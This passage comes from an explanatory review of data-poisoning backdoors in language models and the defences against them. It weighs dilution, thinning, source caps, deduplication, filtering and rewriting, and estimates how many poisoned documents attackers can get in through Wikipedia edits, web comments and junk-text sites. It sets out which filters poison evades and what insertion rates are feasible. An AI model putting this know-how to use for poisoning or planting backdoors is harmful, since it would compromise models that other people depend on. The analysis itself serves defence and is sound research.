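For a neural network, the calculation must track the range of every parameter through every training step. Pythia's pretraining had 143,000 steps, and uncertainty from one step carries over into the next. The ranges can become so wide that they include models both with and without the backdoor, and then the calculation provides no guarantee.

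## Dilution, thinning and filtering as defences

Adding unrelated clean text is a poor defence against a simple backdoor, because it lowers the contamination fraction but leaves the poison count unchanged. An effective defence has to remove poisoned documents or add clean text that shows the right response to the trigger. Each of the several ways to remove poison loses clean data or takes computing power, and an attacker can often replace the removed documents by posting more. Published estimates suggest that getting 250 documents into a training corpus is feasible but takes considerable effort.

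| Defence | Contamination fraction | Poison count | Clean text that contains the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting more unrelated text | Falls | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Keeping a random part of the data | Unchanged | Falls | Falls |
| Limiting documents per source | Falls if the poison has few sources | Falls if the poison has few sources | Little change |
| Removing near-copies | Falls if the poison is repetitive | Falls if the poison is repetitive | Little change |
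| Filtering | Falls if the filter catches poison more often than clean text | Falls | May fall |
| Adding correct responses to the trigger | Little change | Unchanged | Rises |

The last row requires the developer to know the trigger, or at least its general form. The first row assumes an invented trigger, since new web text would include clean uses of an ordinary phrase. The table leaves out later clean training, which acts on a backdoor the model has already learned. It also leaves out voting among separately trained models, which limits how many models each poisoned document can affect.

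### Keeping only part of the data

Thinning means keeping only part of the collected data. If an attacker posts 1,000 poisoned documents and the developer keeps a random 10% of all pages, about 100 poisoned documents remain. In the gibberish experiments, 100 documents did not produce a reliable backdoor. The contamination fraction stays the same, so anyone judging the defence by it would expect no benefit.

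Thinning to 10% discards 90% of the developer's data. Under compute-optimal training, the remaining tenth is enough for a model only a tenth of the size. The attacker can still get 250 poisoned documents into the training set by posting 2,500 instead of 1,000. In general, if the developer keeps a share q of the data, the attacker must post 1/q times as many documents to keep the same poison count.

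Training on the remaining data several times could undo the benefit. *Daedalus-150M* (2026), a report on a small language model, relies on an earlier finding that up to about four passes over the same text work nearly as well as training on new text. A developer could therefore keep a quarter of the corpus, train on it four times and lose little capability. But the model would then see each of the 250 remaining poisoned documents four times, for a total of 1,000 exposures. The pretraining experiments with fixed poison counts don't show whether a model learns as much from seeing one document four times as from seeing four different documents.

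Developers already discard most of what they crawl. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, reports cutting 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion with simple rules about web addresses, length, repetition and language. If poison survived at the same rate of about 15%, an attacker would need roughly 1,650 documents in the crawl for 250 to remain. Poison that reads like ordinary English could survive more often, because these rules don't discard documents at random.

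### Limits on sources and copies

A cap on the number of documents from each website lowers the poison count if the attacker controls only a few sites. With a cap of ten, an attacker would need 25 sites to place 250 documents.

A looser cap, such as 1,000 documents per domain, would achieve little. *Organize the Web* (2025) counts web domains in a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. About 18,500 domains had more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million had fewer. The cap would therefore affect only about one domain in 800 and still admit 250 poisoned documents from a single site.

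A strict cap on text per site can discard a lot of data because large sites supply so much of it. In the web-page part of *RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset of German academic websites, eight hosts supply a third of all tokens. The dataset records each document's source, so users can cap, reweight or exclude those hosts.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that website owners use to feed junk text to AI companies' crawlers. They found that Common Crawl had stored 4,353 distinct junk documents from two hosts, both run by the developer of one such tool. A cap of ten documents per host would reduce these to 20.

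Small sources can also matter more than their size suggests, because developers often set each source's share of training. *Daedalus-150M* gives the example of a source with about 400,000 tokens that is assigned 2% of a 60-billion-token run. Training would repeat that source about 3,000 times, so ten poisoned documents in it would produce 30,000 views. The developers of Daedalus-150M limit every source to four passes, which would reduce that to 40 views and sacrifice almost no clean text.

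Deduplication, which removes repeated text, lowers the poison count only when the poisoned documents resemble one another. *FOLD* (2026) describes fuzzy deduplication, which looks for documents with nearly the same wording, as the dominant method for text. In the study of junk text, one homemade tool reused its pages so often that 179 stored copies contained only 55 distinct documents. The other two tools produced 525 copies with 16 repeats. The gibberish documents in the pretraining experiments would probably survive deduplication too, because each had a different opening and a different string of random tokens.

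Near-copies that escape deduplication can still reinforce one another. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on books with invented 100-token passages inserted. They measured how well a test could distinguish these passages from ones the model had never seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 after ten identical copies, 0.87 when the copies differed in four tokens, and 0.59 after a single copy. The experiment tested memorization, not backdoors, but it suggests that deduplication must remove near-copies as well as exact ones to weaken what a model learns from them.

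### Checking where text comes from

Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the publisher lists it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) proposes that publishers attach a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, to every item. Anyone who downloads the dataset can then discard any item that has changed. This removes all poison added after the listing, but not poison that was already there.

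The check also removes a lot of harmless material. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched the original files. The other 1.8 million had changed, and even resizing an image alters the hash.

For ordinary web pages, Graf and colleagues suggest treating readers' comments separately from the main text, or removing them before training. They found comments on only 3.4% of crawled pages, so removing them would discard little data. If the software recognized comments reliably, removal would eliminate almost all poisoned documents that arrive through them. This seems worthwhile for the developer, although it would not protect against pages that the attacker owns.

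### What a filter has to catch

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents that it catches. If an attacker plants M documents and the filter has recall r, then M(1 − r) get through. To leave fewer than T of them, the developer needs

r > 1 − T/M

For 10,000 planted documents and a limit of 250, recall must be above 97.5%. The table gives the recall needed for other numbers.

| Documents planted | To leave fewer than 250 | To leave fewer than 100 | To leave fewer than 20 |
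|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 90% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 99% | 99.8% |
| 100,000 | 99.75% | 99.9% | 99.98% |

The lower limits matter because some backdoors need fewer than 250 poisoned examples. The language switch, for example, needed as few as 20 in fine-tuning. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker wants therefore can't set a single limit on how many can safely remain.

Filters also discard clean documents. A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.1% discards 10 million of every 10 billion clean documents. Losing so little text hardly matters. The larger problem is that the discarded documents include about a thousand clean ones for every poisoned one, so someone who read 1,000 of them at random would expect to find one poisoned document, and might not recognize it.

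Some filters come close to the recall required. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes one for image-text data that caught 98.4% of the poison on average across 19 attacks, and at least 90% in every case. At those rates, it would miss 160 of 10,000 planted items on average, and up to 1,000. It also flagged 5.4% of clean items, which would be 540 million in a corpus of 10 billion. The best of the three rival filters caught 46.9% of the poison.

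Filters for text have done worse. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests three anomaly detectors, which look for unusual examples, on poisoned fine-tuning data that reads normally. Most versions caught nothing, and the most successful one missed more than half of the poison. An attacker could make up for what it caught by supplying less than twice as much poison.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) compares filters with a control that removes 10% of the data at random. This comparison is useful because a filter that catches poison no more often than clean text only thins the data. By that standard, the quality filters that developers normally use offer little protection. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran the data from three published poisoning attacks through public filtering pipelines, and the poisoned examples survived at rates within 6.4 percentage points of their clean originals.

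The same researchers tested code from Poison Fountain, a service that supplies AI crawlers with deliberately faulty material. About two-thirds of the code samples they checked had defects, but 93.6% of the code passed a public pipeline, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. These pipelines filter documents mainly by their form. For one tool that generates meaningless text, the share of pages that passed a single pipeline ranged from 0% to 92%, depending on the page's format.

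Filters work much better when the developer knows what to look for. *DETER* (2026) uses a classifier to remove medical text from a pretraining corpus. When set to catch nearly all medical text, the classifier removed 99% of medical documents and 20% of all tokens. More than half of the documents it removed were not medical. At the setting that best balanced missed medical documents against wrongly removed ones, it missed 15% of medical documents. If an attacker had planted 10,000 documents on a known topic, the same recall would leave 100 at the first setting and 1,500 at the second.

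Filtering is difficult partly because many documents mix topics. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that only about 23% of documents in its corpus contain no medical tokens, so a filter that accepts or rejects whole documents has to discard a lot of clean text or let some medical text through. A poisoned comment at the bottom of a long article presents the same problem.

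Broad filters of this kind are practical. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses a word list to select about 8% of documents for a classifier to examine, and running the classifier took about 0.83% as much computation as training the model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) replaced the 9.3% of pretraining data that its filter flagged as discussing AI with other text, and the resulting models performed about as well on tests of general ability as models trained on unfiltered data.

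A backdoor may not have a known topic to filter for. Hu and colleagues say that filters would need near-perfect recall to stop their attack, and their most effective poison looks like ordinary technical writing. Testing suspicious data by itself can also mislead, since the poison Clarke and colleagues studied had little effect until they mixed it with clean examples.

### Rewriting the text

Some developers use a language model to rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives this rephrasing by using GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase 257 to 310 documents for each of four attacks. The last column of the table shows how many documents an attacker would have to plant for 250 to survive.

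| Poison | Survived rewriting | Planted documents needed to leave 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 1.2% | about 21,000 |
| Repetition of earlier instructions after a trigger | 1.0% | 25,000 |
| Trigger for answering harmful requests | 6.7% | about 3,700 |
| False claims that one company is better than another | 65.3% | about 380 |

Rewriting removes gibberish as well as a filter with nearly 99% recall would, and the developer doesn't have to identify the poison or discard any documents. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only 3 surviving documents out of 257, and the true survival rate could be around 3%. Rewriting protects much less against false claims, because a good paraphrase preserves a sentence's meaning.

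The harmful answers survived rewriting in 70% of documents, but their trigger usually disappeared, which would break the backdoor. A trigger that belongs naturally in the text, such as a file path in a technical guide, might survive more often, but the researchers did not test one. Rewriting protects the model only if the developer leaves the original pages out of training.

### How much poison can reach a corpus

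The dilution argument assumes that an attacker can place only a limited number of documents in a training corpus. Such a limit exists, but it may be well above 250 documents.

Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Souly and colleagues restate this as 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which is the same only if the poisoned articles are of average length and the attacker replaces all their text. Carlini and colleagues calculated the figure from public records, without making any edits themselves. They expect bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker below it. But English Wikipedia has more than six million articles, so even a thousandth of their estimate would be about 400 articles. Their estimates for the 35 other languages they examined ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

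The publisher of such a copy can reduce the risk by waiting. Carlini and colleagues calculate that holding each article for a day would let editors reverse 90% of malicious changes, compared with 50% for a five-minute hold. An attacker would then need about 2,500 edits for 250 to survive, up from 500.

Wikipedia is a small part of most training corpora, so Graf and colleagues studied public comments on ordinary websites. They simulated the whole process on stored pages and posted nothing on real sites. Their estimate of the probability that an attempt on a random crawled page puts text into the final corpus is

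0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The chance that an attempt to insert a poisoned comment succeeds depends on the share of crawled pages that have comments, the share of inserted comments that remain after software extracts the page's text, and the share of the resulting documents that pass the developer's filters. If about 0.13% of attempts succeed, it would take roughly 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the training data.

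Most of these attempts would take little work, because 96.6% of the pages have no comments and an attacker would skip them. About 6,300 of the attempts would end in a comment. Only about 23% of the pages with comments accept them from people without an account, so an attacker limited to those would have to try more pages, about 820,000. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages.

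The estimate may also be too favourable to the attacker. It covers only pages that Common Crawl had already visited, so it leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns to collect a new comment. It also assumes that no moderator removes the comment first. The comments averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain about 9,400 words of poison, compared with 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiments. No one has shown that so little text can plant a backdoor.

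Advertising fails altogether as a route into crawled text. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on crawled pages and found no advertisers' text in any of them, because the advertisements load only after a page opens in a browser. They also used a language model to revise comments over several rounds to try to get more past the filters, but survival did not improve significantly.

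Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three junk-text sites that people had disclosed on Reddit. They also checked two crawls against FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl. Those crawls had captured 36 pages from one of the sites, and one of those pages had reached FineWeb. At that rate, an attacker would need about 9,000 captured pages to get 250 into FineWeb, although a rate based on one page is very rough. The sites serve nonsense or faulty code with no trigger, so the findings show that unwanted text can reach a training dataset but are not evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor this way.

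### Who has the advantage

Souly and colleagues argue that attacks become easier as models grow, because there are more places to plant text while the number of documents needed barely changes. This depends on where the extra data comes from. If a developer doubles the corpus by keeping twice as many of the pages already crawled, a posted document is about twice as likely to get in, so the attacker needs to post only half as many. The attacker gains nothing if the developer instead buys the rights to a million books.

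Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored", because the attacker must choose the poisoned text first and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model. It also argues that attackers gain little from knowing that a small number of poisoned texts is enough, since their main difficulty is getting access to the training data.

That last point is hard to reconcile with the estimates for comments, where each attempt has only a small chance of success, so the number of documents needed matters a great deal. At 0.13% per attempt, an attacker would need about 115 million attempts to place the 155,000 documents that make up 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus, compared with 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents. Most attackers probably couldn't make 115 million attempts, but 190,000 may be feasible.

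Moving second helps the developer mostly after someone has discovered the trigger. Before then, the developer is looking for a few hundred documents among billions. Once the trigger is known, the developer can search the corpus for every document that contains it and remove them before the next training run. The existing model can also be trained to ignore the trigger, which took only about 200 corrective examples in experiments by Bouger and colleagues. But by then people may have been using the model for months, and the attacker can post new text with a different trigger for the next crawl.

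Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't guarantee clean data, and that for agents the more practical defence is to check each command before it runs. A developer can confine the agent to a restricted environment, allow only certain commands or require a person to approve risky ones. Whatever the trigger, a backdoored agent has to issue the attacker's command to do any harm, so the check works equally well whether the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents or 250,000. The check doesn't protect against gibberish or biased answers, because neither involves a command to block.
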